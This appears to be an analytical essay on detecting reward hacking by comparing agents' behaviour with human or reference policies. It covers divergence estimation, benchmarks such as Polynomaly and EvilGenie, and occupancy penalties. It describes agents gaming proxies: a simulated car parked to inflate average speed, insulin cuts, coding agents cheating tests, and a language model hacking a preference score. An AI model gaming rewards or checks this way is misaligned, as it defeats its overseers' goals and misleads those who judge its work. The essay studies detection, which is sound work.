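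An average over people's situations misses what the agent does in situations people never reach. Suppose the description of the laughing robot's situation includes how long it has already been laughing. People are never in the second minute of a laugh, so the average gives that situation no weight. Averaging over the agent's own situations would give it weight, but there are no human data to compare with. Comparing the marginal distributions of laugh durations works better here, because it detects that the agent got into that situation at all.

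Conditional comparisons also depend on how well the analyst describes situations. If the description covers only tone of voice, as in the robot's input, a joke and bad news delivered in the same tone count as one situation.

No single statistic covers all of this, so it makes sense to pick several, starting with those the proxy reward is likely to distort (for the robot, the frequency and duration of laughs). But testing more statistics raises the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

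### Bins, empty bins and the direction of KL

Laugh durations are continuous, so the analyst has to group them into bins before computing a divergence from a histogram. Grouping transforms the data, so the computed divergence can't exceed the true one. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence between two continuous distributions is the highest value that finite sets of bins can give or approach.

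Bins that are too wide could hide the three-minute laugh. Ten equal bins from zero to 198 seconds would each be about 20 seconds wide, so every human laugh would fall in the first bin, along with nearly all of the agent's laughs.

Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because few of them contain any human laughs. In *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*, Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021) study this trade-off for the frontier integral, a relative of KL divergence that always lies between 0 and 1. Coarse bins make two distributions look closer than they are, and small samples make them look farther apart. The researchers show that these errors balance when the number of bins grows as the cube root of the sample size, and this rule clearly beat the alternatives in simulations with at least 10,000 observations. The robot's data contain roughly 1,100 human laughs, and the cube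 root of that is about ten, but this is only a guide because the theory doesn't specify the constant or cover plain KL divergence.

Some bins will be empty on the human side whatever their width. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, point out that computing KL divergence straight from the two histograms then has infinite bias, since there is always some chance that the agent's sample lands in a bin where the human sample has nothing. They avoid this by adding a constant to every human count, which is a form of smoothing. But the constant can dominate the result. In the example that counts seconds, with about 1,045 seconds of human laughter, different choices give:

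| Treatment of the empty human bin | Human share | KL, agent from people |
|---|---|---|
| Add one second to each bin | 0.00096 | 0.74 |
| Add half a second to each bin | 0.00048 | 0.86 |
| Set to one in a million | 0.000001 | 1.92 |
| Set to one in ten billion | 0.0000000001 | 3.51 |

The last two rows show what a programmer might get by adding a tiny number just to avoid dividing by zero. Liu and colleagues suggest adding one half as a rule of thumb. They found that this works well when there are many bins relative to the sample size and remains competitive when there are few.

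Smoothing makes the estimated divergence finite, but the estimate can still be far from the true value. Bu and colleagues prove that no estimator of KL divergence is reliable for every pair of distributions. Their proof uses pairs of reference distributions that are hard to distinguish from a sample. In one version of their construction, half of an agent's actions are of a kind that people take with probability 0.0005, and the divergence is 3.1. If people take them with probability $e^{-1000}$ instead, the divergence is 499. A sample of 100 human actions would include none of this kind about 95% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second.

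Estimation becomes possible if there is a limit on how many times more often the agent does something than people do. For the smoothed estimator, the agent's sample must be large compared with the number of bins, and the human sample must be large compared with the number of bins times that limit. In the seconds example, the agent falls in the longer bin about 345 times as often as people do, so the estimator needs much more human data than agent data, and human data are more expensive to collect.

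The direction of the KL divergence also affects what it detects. The divergence of the agent from people, used in the calculations above, is large when the agent does things that people rarely do, while the divergence of people from the agent is large when the agent fails to do things that people do. An agent that never laughs has a divergence of only 0.015 per step from people who laugh 1.5% of the time, but the divergence of people from that agent is infinite. Hong and colleagues average over the person's behaviour because their data come from the person and because a good model should allow for whatever people do. To catch bizarre behaviour, the average should be taken over the agent's behaviour. Hussain and colleagues used the symmetric version, which responds to both kinds of failure but doesn't distinguish between them.

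### Telling a difference from noise

Two samples of the same people's laughs would also have a divergence above zero. If the agent's sample is very large and $n$ human laughs fall into $k$ well-filled bins, chance alone produces a symmetric KL divergence of about

$$\frac{k-1}{n}$$

when the symmetric version adds the two directions. For 1,100 laughs this is 0.008 with ten bins and 0.09 with a hundred. More sophisticated estimation can't remove errors of this size. According to *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025), the error that any method can guarantee in estimating a distribution, measured in KL divergence, is at least of the order of the number of outcomes divided by the sample size.

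Hussain and colleagues do not report their bin width, how they treated empty bins, or any comparison of people with other people. Almost none of batch-DQN's 0.19 would be noise with ten bins, but noise could account for nearly half of it with a hundred. The ranking of the two agents is more reliable than either value because both comparisons use the same human histogram and presumably the same bins.

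The obvious baseline is the divergence between two halves of the human data. If an agent's divergence from people is no higher than this, the agent is within the range of human variation on that statistic. The comparison is fair only if the samples are the same size. Under the approximation above, noise adds about four times as much to the divergence between two halves of the human sample as to the divergence between the whole human sample and a very large agent sample. A fair test compares one half of the human laughs with the other half, and then with an equally large sample of the agent's.

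A permutation test turns this into a probability. The analyst pools the agent's laughs with people's, reassigns the labels at random thousands of times, and recomputes the divergence each time. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a divergence at least as large as the observed one.

This test would miss the three-minute laugh in the illustration. Suppose the agent's sample has 1,000 laughs, one of them 198 seconds long, and the human sample has 1,100. A random shuffle puts the long laugh on the agent's side 48% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.48, even for the version that counts seconds and gives 0.85. Generating more laughs from the agent hardly helps. With 10,000 laughs and ten long ones, all ten stay on the agent's side in about 35% of shuffles. The limit is the size of the human sample. Even if people did laugh for over ten seconds once in every 1,000 laughs, a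 third of samples of 1,100 would contain no such laugh. We therefore judge a three-minute laugh to be abnormal mainly from general knowledge about people, and the recordings add little evidence.

Shuffling individual laughs also treats them as independent, but they come from only ten actors, each with their own way of laughing. The baseline should therefore split the data by actor, with five in each half. A permutation test could treat the agent as an eleventh actor, compute how far each of the eleven is from the other ten, and check whether the agent is the most unusual. Even if it is, the p-value can't go below 1/11, or about 0.09, so ten actors are too few to reach the conventional 0.05 threshold.

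A bootstrap gives a range instead of a probability. The analyst draws ten people at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, recomputes the agent's divergence from that group, and does this many times. The spread of the results estimates how much the divergence depends on who was in the sample, but the estimate is rough with so few people.

With data from enough people, almost any agent would show a statistically significant difference from them, since no agent matches human behaviour exactly. A low p-value is then little help in judging whether the difference is large enough to matter.

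### Alternatives to a divergence between histograms

The most informative number in the laughing robot comparison is the length of the longest laugh, which was 198 seconds for the robot and 9 for humans. The maximum needs no bins or smoothing, but it tends to be higher for an agent that laughs more often, even if its laugh durations follow the human distribution. Quantiles don't have this problem, but the analyst must choose one far enough into the tail. The 99th percentile would miss a fault that affects one laugh in 1,000, and the human 99.9th percentile depends on the one or two longest laughs in the sample.

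The Wasserstein distance uses all the quantiles. For a single quantity such as duration, its simplest form is the average gap between the two sets of quantiles:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\int_0^1\left|F_P^{-1}(u)-F_Q^{-1}(u)\right|\,du$$

where $F_P^{-1}(u)$ is the duration that a fraction $u$ of the agent's laughs do not exceed. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, note that the definition works whether or not the two distributions overlap, so empty bins are not a problem. The result is also in seconds, which makes it easier to interpret.

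The Wasserstein distance depends on how long an extreme laugh lasts, which a histogram with one bin for everything over ten seconds doesn't record. If the agent matches people except that its longest laugh in 1,000 lasts 198 seconds instead of 9, the distance is 0.19 seconds. If that laugh lasted 11 seconds, the distance would be 0.002 seconds. A variant that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root gives 6.0 seconds for the 198-second laugh, so it exposes rare extremes better. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a popular alternative that takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is only 0.001 in either case.

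The simple version might not have separated the two trained agents. Its value is always at least the difference in means, which was 0.20 seconds for NFQ and 0.19 for batch-DQN, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how far each value would exceed that minimum. It is also hard to estimate for many statistics at once. Ramdas and colleagues report that with $d$ statistics, for $d$ of three or more, the estimation error shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$. With ten statistics, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

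Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the agent from people. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label each example by its source, train the classifier on part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the sources are the same, accuracy should be near 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ test examples. With 400 test examples, an accuracy above about 54% is significant at the 5% level. In one experiment, a small neural network detected the difference between positive and negative facial expressions in 99.7% of trials with about 200 test examples, and gave a false alarm in 0.2% of trials with no difference.

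A classifier can take whole stretches of conversation as input, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between duration, frequency and timing in advance. The examples it classifies most confidently also show how the agent's behaviour differs from people's. To test timing, the analyst can give it pairs of what the partner just said and whether a laugh followed, some from people and some from the agent. If the partners' speech is similar in both sets, the classifier can only tell them apart by how people and the agent respond to it. If it isn't, the classifier may just be detecting a difference in topic. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) develops a version of the test that corrects for this by estimating how much more common each situation is in one set than in the other.

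Lopez-Paz and Oquab also compare real pairs with shuffled ones. The same test would show whether an agent's laughs depend on its partner's speech at all. An agent that laughed at bad news would pass, because its laughs depend on what its partner says. The test therefore can't replace the comparison with people.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the classifier accuracy test as underpowered, and as unsuitable for small datasets because it can't use the full sample to compute the statistic. The test is also poor at finding rare faults. If one in 1,000 of an agent's laughs is abnormal and the rest match people's, even a perfect classifier that sees one laugh at a time is right only 50.05% of the time. A classifier may also succeed for a trivial reason, such as background noise in only one set of recordings.

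### Which people to compare with

All of these methods measure how far an agent's behaviour is from that of a particular group of people. For the laughing robot, the group was ten actors, whose laughs may differ from those in the ordinary conversations a companion robot would have. A divergence from the actors therefore combines any difference in setting with any fault in the agent. Recordings of ordinary users talking to each other in the robot's intended setting would be a better reference, but collecting them would take longer than reusing an existing dataset.

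Pooling people with different habits causes a subtler problem. Suppose half of them laugh 0.5% of the time and the other half 2.5%. An agent that laughs 1.5% of the time has a divergence of zero from the pool, although it laughs three times as much as the first half and 60% as much as the second. People in the two groups have divergences from the pool of about 0.005 and 0.003 per step, so the measure rates the agent as closer to human behaviour than any of them. The same can happen when an analyst pools cultures with different habits, and the average might not suit users in any of them.

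An agent that copied one person perfectly could also score badly. When the pool gives $m$ people equal weight, any one person's KL divergence from the pool can be as high as $\log m$. For ten people that is 2.3, which is higher than the 1.41 for an agent that laughs half the time. If there are enough data per person, comparing the agent with each person separately solves this, because the smallest divergence shows whether the agent resembles any of them.

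The designers also have to decide whether the reference should be typical behaviour or good behaviour. Hussain and colleagues did not treat their actors as models of good conversation, and Hong and colleagues list several ways people's decisions are systematically poor, such as giving too much weight to the near future. People can also be bad at a task because it is new to them, for example when steering a robotic arm with unfamiliar controls. A reference of typical behaviour is enough to catch a three-minute laugh, which would be abnormal for almost anyone. An agent meant to listen as well as a skilled counsellor should be compared with skilled counsellors, but there are fewer of them to record, so the estimates are noisier, and somebody has to decide who counts as skilled.

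## Simulations in which the true objective is known

In a simulation, the programmers write the true reward as well as the proxy, so they can test whether a high divergence goes with a bad outcome. The recordings of the laughing robot don't allow this test, because nobody measured whether users would have enjoyed talking to it. The programmers train agents on the proxy and label each one good or bad by the true reward it earns, without looking at its divergence. They can then count how many of the bad agents have a high divergence (hits) and how many of the good ones do (false alarms).

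Even in a simulation, researchers have to choose which objective counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues used a simulator in which an agent controls the insulin of a patient with type 1 diabetes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also used one in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, an earlier version of *Correlated Proxies*. Pan's group took the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true objective, which is how a patient short of money might see it. Laidlaw's group took health risk as the true objective and the cost of insulin as the proxy. An agent that lowers risk by giving a lot of expensive insulin could therefore count as reward hacking for Pan's group and as a success for Laidlaw's, even though its divergence from a given reference policy would be the same in both cases.

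### The car that refuses to merge

In the traffic simulation that Pan and colleagues used, cars join a motorway from a slip road. Most of them follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can but slows down when it gets too close to the one in front. A trained policy controls the acceleration of the rest. It receives only the positions and speeds of its own cars and those directly ahead and behind. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars.

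Policies with small networks learn to merge, which slows the motorway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. This raises the proxy reward, average speed, even though the person in the stopped car never arrives. As an example with invented speeds, suppose that 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays put, the other 20 continue at 30 and the average is 600/21, or about 28.6.

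The change from merging to parking happens suddenly at a certain network size, where the proxy reward jumps and the true reward falls sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. They built nine proxies across four simulations: traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Five of the proxies led to a lower true reward, and for four of them the drop came with a phase transition.

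Designers who had tested only small networks would have had no warning of this, and the proxy reward doesn't always give one either. When the researchers let a traffic policy control acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed roughly constant while its true reward fell.

Some of the failures are more debatable than others. In the epidemic simulation, an agent adjusts the level of social distancing every day, and one proxy reward omits the political cost. With this proxy, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan's group counts this as a failure because strict rules may provoke unrest when the public sees few signs of illness, but someone who cared only about health and the economy would call it an improvement.

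### How the Polynomaly task works

Pan and colleagues used these policies to build Polynomaly, a test for detectors. A detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and has to classify the unknown one as problematic or not, without access to the true reward. The test uses rollouts, which are complete runs of the simulation.

1. The researchers train policies with networks of different sizes and estimate each one's true reward over 5 rollouts in traffic or 32 in the epidemic.
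2. One of the paper's authors labels each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the others. The ambiguous policies are left out.
3. A policy with a small or medium-sized network and an acceptable true reward serves as the trusted policy.
4. The unknown policy runs in the simulation. At every tenth step in traffic, and every step in the epidemic, the detector takes the unknown policy's action distribution and the trusted policy's action distribution in the same situation.
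5. The detector computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the squared Hellinger distance between the two.
6. It reduces these values to one score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

A traffic rollout lasts 270 steps and so gives 27 comparisons, while an epidemic rollout gives 200.

This comparison is conditional on the situation and averaged over the situations that the unknown agent encounters. Human recordings rarely cover all of those situations, but the trusted policy returns an action distribution for any of them. That distribution may not be sensible, though, in situations the policy never encountered in training.

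Polynomaly uses a smaller trained network as the reference instead of people. The test measures how well divergence from acceptable behaviour predicts a low true reward, but not whether people would be an acceptable reference.

### How well the detectors did

The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on all five tasks.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
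|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

These percentages come from very few policies. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which make 21 pairs, so 81.0% means that the detector ordered 17 pairs correctly. A random ordering would do at least this well about 9% of the time. The chance is about 3% for the 88.9% on the bottleneck task and about 1% for the 88.1% on the epidemic task, and those are the best results in a table of fifteen.

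Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score across thresholds. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) with recall (the share of problematic policies that are flagged). On the first task, the best score is 0.824 for all three detectors. Flagging all ten policies gives the same score, so no detector did better than flagging everything, at any threshold. The range of Hellinger did much better on the epidemic task, where its F1 score of 0.923 corresponds to flagging seven policies, including all six problematic ones.

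In the third task, the one with the parked car, the two detectors that take a mean did little better than chance. This is surprising, since a person watching the simulation would presumably notice the car within seconds, and the paper doesn't explain it. One possible reason is that the trusted policy for this task has a single hidden layer of four units and had probably never been parked beside moving traffic, so its preferred action there may mean little. Policies can also differ in how randomly they choose their acceleration, which raises the divergence even if they drive in much the same way.

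A hand-picked statistic, such as the longest time a car stands still, would probably have detected the parked car, just as the longest laugh revealed the robot. A histogram of accelerations might have missed it, because a parked car and a car cruising at a steady speed both have zero acceleration.

In the epidemic task, a mean over days can hide a few large departures from the trusted policy. In an invented example, one agent has a divergence of 0.01 on 196 days out of 200 and 0.6 on the other four, so its mean divergence is 0.022. Another agent has a harmless divergence of 0.03 every day, which gives it a higher mean. The ranges are 0.59 for the first agent and zero for the second, which puts them in the right order. Something like this could explain the result, because an agent that tightens restrictions early may agree with the trusted policy on most days.

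But the range is no better in general. It did better than both means on two tasks and worse on three, and each detector fell below 60% on at least one task. To pick the best detector for their own task, designers would need labelled policies, which they don't have if they can't measure the true objective. Polynomaly sets the ambiguous agents aside, which these designers also can't do.

### Penalising distance from a reference policy

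Laidlaw's group used the same kinds of divergence as a penalty during training. They reused three of Pan's simulators and added a small grid on which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can hack its reward by standing at a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

- In traffic, a network learned to imitate cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model.
- For insulin, a network learned to imitate an automatic controller that sets the dose from the current error in glucose, the accumulated error and the rate of change.
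- In the epidemic, a network learned to imitate a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used against COVID-19.
- On the tomato grid, the reference was a policy trained on the true reward, with a 10% chance of a random action added to leave room for improvement.

Only the epidemic reference includes real human behaviour, while the traffic reference imitates a formula for it. We can therefore learn about people from these experiments only to the extent that the references resemble how people behave.

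Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with no penalty, a KL penalty on action distributions, or a KL penalty on occupancy measures. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, and values closer to zero are better. Traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Insulin | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.64 | −12.26 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.02 | −29.57 |
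| Action-distribution penalty | −1.33 | −73.38 | −12.20 |
| Occupancy penalty | −1.25 | −48.88 | −11.73 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.41 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, the agents did far worse than the reference in all three simulations. In the traffic simulation, either penalty fixed the problem and left the agent driving better than the reference. In the insulin simulation, only the occupancy penalty improved on the reference, and it closed most of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward. Agents with the action-distribution penalty performed roughly as well as the reference. In the revised paper, chi-squared versions of the penalties gave similar results, with scores of −1.15 in traffic and −47.5 for insulin under the occupancy penalty.

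The penalised results use the best weight for each penalty, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. The results depend heavily on this weight. In the traffic simulation, an occupancy penalty with a weight of 0.0001 gave −1.25, while half that weight gave −53.39, nearly as bad as no penalty.

Laidlaw's group therefore tried a rule that doesn't need the true reward. It chooses the weight at which the divergence drops most compared with a slightly smaller weight. In traffic, the occupancy penalty still reached −1.25, while the action-distribution penalty fell to −55.10. But for insulin, even the occupancy penalty gave −181.65, about two and a half times as bad as the reference. The paper describes these results as close to the best achievable, which is fair for traffic but not for insulin.

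### Similar doses, different glucose levels

The insulin simulation shows why the two penalties can differ so much. Laidlaw and colleagues found that policies with nearly identical doses could still produce very different glucose levels. Each dose has only a small effect, but the agent gives one every five minutes, and the effects add up.

Consider an invented patient. The reference policy's doses vary from one step to the next with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, and the agent's doses vary by the same amount but average 0.01 units less. If both distributions are normal, the KL divergence between the action distributions is

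$$\frac{0.01^2}{2\times 0.05^2}=0.02$$

A day has 288 five-minute steps, so the patient is 2.9 units short by the end of the day. If each missing unit raises glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre and nothing corrects it, the level ends up about 115 too high. Suppose the end-of-day readings have a standard deviation of 30 under both the reference policy and the agent's policy. The KL divergence between the two distributions of readings is then about 7.4, several hundred times the divergence between the doses.

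An agent rewarded for saving money on insulin can raise its reward by making this kind of small, consistent cut. A penalty on action distributions has to be very strict to prevent it, and it then also rules out small helpful changes, such as a slightly larger dose after a meal. This is probably why agents with the action-distribution penalty did no better than the reference. The occupancy penalty applies to the glucose levels themselves, so it can permit different doses as long as the levels stay in the usual range.

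Comparing a finished insulin agent's doses with a doctor's could show a low divergence even while the patient's glucose climbs, so it makes sense to include the situations the agent brings about in the behaviour statistics.

### Occupancy measures as detectors

The 2024 version of the paper also tests the two divergences as detectors. The researchers divided every training run into ten segments. For each segment they recorded both divergences from the reference policy and whether the agent was reward hacking, meaning that it earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the reference. The AUROC values were:

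| | Occupancy KL | Action-distribution KL |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | 100% | 89% |
| Traffic | 100% | 98% |
| Insulin | 99% | 79% |
| Epidemic | 94% | 82% |

Occupancy did better in every simulation, and by the widest margin for insulin, where the argument about small doses leads one to expect it.

These figures are much higher than Polynomaly's, even for action distributions. In their traffic simulations, both studies used average speed as the proxy for journey time, and in both a car ended up parked. Yet action-distribution KL scored 98% here, and mean Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 52.7% in Polynomaly. The different reference policies and divergences may explain part of the gap, but the mix of agents probably matters more.

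Laidlaw and colleagues describe the test as covering all their training runs, which presumably includes runs with heavy penalties. Agents in those runs stay close to the reference policy and have little opportunity to hack, so almost any divergence measure will distinguish them from an agent that hacks by parking its car. The policies in Polynomaly varied in network size and were not penalized for departing from the trusted policy, so acceptable policies could differ from it in harmless ways and cause false alarms. An agent that designers want to check after ordinary training is more like Polynomaly's. Ten segments of one run also resemble each other, so they provide less independent evidence than ten separate runs would.

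Even with an AUROC of 100%, designers would have to choose a threshold without access to the true reward, and the insulin results show that a reasonable rule for setting a penalty's weight can perform very badly.

### Good policies also depart from the reference

With a strict enough threshold, any check of this kind will flag the best agents along with the worst. In the last row of the table of true rewards, an agent trained directly on the true objective scored −0.93 in traffic, against −2.28 for the imitation of human driving. Because the two policies have different true rewards, their occupancy measures must also differ. The same applies to the agents trained on the true objective that scored −43.41 for insulin and −2.65 in the epidemic.

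Heavier penalties provide more direct evidence. In the traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues raised the weight of the action-distribution penalty to forty times its best value, which kept the agent closer to the human driving model. The true reward fell from −1.33 to −2.11, and the agent lost most of its improvement over the reference.

Good agents can also differ from the reference, but this matters less if bad agents are much farther from it. In traffic, the agent trained on the true objective earned 1.35 more true reward than the reference, while the unpenalised agent earned 55.1 less. In the epidemic, the corresponding figures were 9.6 more and 17.3 less. A gap in true reward isn't a divergence, but a large gap does require a large difference in occupancy. The unpenalised traffic agent must therefore be far from the reference, which should make it easier to find a threshold that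 catches it and lets a good driver through. The epidemic figures are less encouraging, because the good agent must also be some distance from the reference.

Neither study reports how often its detectors flag agents trained on the true objective. One of the studies already has such agents, so the test would be simple, and it would measure the false alarms that matter most to a designer who wants an agent to outperform people. Until someone runs it, a high divergence from human driving is best treated as a reason to inspect the agent's driving.

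Measuring distance from a known failure might cause fewer false alarms than measuring distance from human behaviour, because an excellent driver behaves very differently from the average human but also from a parked car. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in training by rewarding agents when their occupancy measure differed from that of an agent that had already hacked its reward. The best result in traffic was −1.07, slightly better than with the penalty for leaving the reference.

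For insulin, the occupancy version gave −93.15, worse than the reference policy. It was also sensitive to the weight in traffic, where doubling it from 0.005 to 0.01 took the true reward from −1.08 to −204.99, over three times as bad as the failure the agent was avoiding. An agent can move far from one kind of bad driving by adopting another. The method also requires designers to have already found the failure.

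### Tests on more agents and newer ones

The revised paper by Laidlaw and colleagues adds a small language model that learns to answer prompts. Its proxy reward is the score from a small model trained on preference data, and the score from a much larger model is used as the true objective. The larger model may have faults of its own, so the true objective is less certain here than the word "known" suggests.

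The median true score was 8.8 with a very light KL penalty and 16.8 with the best KL weight. A chi-squared penalty reached 16.9 and was more consistent. When another language model compared the trained model's answers with those of the reference, the median win rates were similar (51.5% for KL and 52.8% for chi-squared). But one of the five KL runs had hacked its reward and won only 11.9% of comparisons, while the worst chi-squared run won 52.0%.

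Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, also tested six detectors on a much larger set of conventional agents, from 15 environments that included Atari games and simulated robots. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the combined system had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. So about one alarm in five was false, and that share would be higher where reward hacking is rarer than in those episodes.

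Most of that system doesn't compare behaviour. Two of its detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, so they can't run where nobody measures the true objective. The detector closest to the check described here uses normal episodes to learn how likely each action is after the previous two. It then computes the perplexity of a new episode, which is higher when the actions are less predictable from that pattern, and flags the episode if its perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the mean for normal episodes.

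The logarithm of perplexity is the KL divergence from normal behaviour plus the entropy of the agent's own behaviour, a measure of how varied it is. An agent that repeats one very common sequence of actions therefore has a low perplexity, even though its behaviour is far from normal. This is a weakness because going round in circles to collect the same small reward is a common form of reward hacking. Shihab and colleagues list a boat that circles for checkpoints as an example, though they assign it to a different detector.

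For agents built on language models, the closest successor to Polynomaly is *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026). It follows Pan and colleagues in treating reward hacking as an anomaly, and has language models look for the hacks within a cluster of coding attempts. The rest of the cluster serves as the reference behaviour, which requires no extra data collection because common training methods already generate several attempts at each task. But if most attempts contain the same kind of hack, the honest one is the anomaly. The benchmark has a setting for the share of benign attempts, so it can be used to test how much this matters.

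Polynomaly's labels came from one person's reading of the true rewards. Other recent benchmarks label reward hacking differently. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants hacks in text-based games so that software can count with certainty how often an agent uses them. *EvilGenie* (2025) gives coding agents some visible tests, keeps others hidden, and treats passing only the visible ones as a sign of cheating, though some agents cheated and still failed the visible tests. People reviewed every solution that any of its detectors flagged, which gives a verified false-alarm rate but only a lower bound on the amount of cheating. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public datasets, with 92,761 rows in total, to test how well language models detect reward hacking without extra training.

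Detecting when reward hacking begins is a separate difficulty. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how well detectors could find this point in six training runs. General-purpose coding agents often recognised reward hacking but were unreliable about when it began. They reacted either too early, to superficial signs, or too late, after the shortcut had already become dominant. A late answer is not much use to a designer who wants to go back to the last good version of an agent.

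These benchmarks mostly test whether a model or a program can recognise cheating in an agent's record. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a limit on what such a record can reveal when the automatic verifier that grades answers during training sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose two accounts of which answers are correct both fit the record, but the agent is reward hacking under only one of them. A monitor that sees only the record must respond the same way in both cases, so its detection rate when the agent is hacking equals its false-alarm rate when the agent is not. Data on human behaviour would come from outside the record and could help decide between the two accounts, provided that people's behaviour is a guide to which answers are correct.

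## What closeness to human behaviour guarantees

Several theorems address the second inference, from behaviour to the true objective. Some limit how badly an agent can do if it stays close to its reference, while others describe agents that stay close and still fail. These results are compatible because they use different divergences and references.

### Small KL divergence and a bounded objective

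The simplest guarantee is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that doesn't involve the proxy reward at all. Suppose the true objective gives every complete run of behaviour a score $V$ between 0 and $B$. If $P$ is the distribution of the agent's runs and $Q$ the distribution of people's, then

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_P[V]-\mathbb{E}_Q[V]\right|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, a KL divergence of 0.02 means the agent's average is within 1 point of people's average. A divergence of 0.5 means it is within 5 points. At a divergence of 2, the bound is 10 points, which is the whole scale, so it gives no information.

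This guarantee holds for every objective on the scale, so designers don't need to know exactly what their objective is. But it only limits how far an agent's average score can be from the human average. If people average 4 out of 10, an agent with a divergence of 0.02 averages between 3 and 5. An agent also can't beat people by 5 points unless its divergence from them is at least 0.5, so designers who require closeness rule out large improvements as well as large failures.

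The guarantee requires a divergence measured over the full behaviour. The laughing robot's 0.19 covers only laugh durations, and by the data-processing inequality it is a lower bound on the full divergence, which could be much larger. KL divergence also accumulates over a run, since the total is the expected sum of the divergences at each decision. An agent that makes 40 decisions a second, with an average divergence of 0.0001 per decision, reaches a total of 2.4 in ten minutes. Applying the guarantee to occupancy measures avoids this accumulation, and it then limits the difference in average reward per step.

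### What the proxy's correlation adds

Pinsker's inequality ignores the proxy reward, although a rise in a reasonable proxy is some evidence of a rise in the true reward. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues uses that evidence. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces, and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be their standard deviations there. Then

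$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, and the second is a deduction for how far the agent's occupancy measure has moved.

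The proof writes the standardised proxy as $r$ times the standardised true reward plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in behaviour with chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by 2 standard deviations. Raising it that much requires a divergence of at least 4, at which the guaranteed true gain is $(2-0.6\times 2)/0.8=1$ standard deviation. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at a divergence of about 11.1. At 25, the formula gives $(2-0.6\times 5)/0.8=-1.25$, so the agent may have done worse than the reference.

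*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sharpens this by computing the worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. Its penalty subtracts the square of the proxy gain from the chi-squared divergence, because the proxy gain already accounts for that part of the change in behaviour. With standardised rewards and a proxy gain of $g$, the worst true gain is $rg-\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$. The table compares the two for $r=0.8$ and $g=2$.

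| Chi-squared divergence | True gain guaranteed by Theorem 5.1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | −1.25 | −1.15 |

So Theorem 5.1 is conservative when the agent has diverged no further from human behaviour than it had to, but both calculations give the same break-even divergence.

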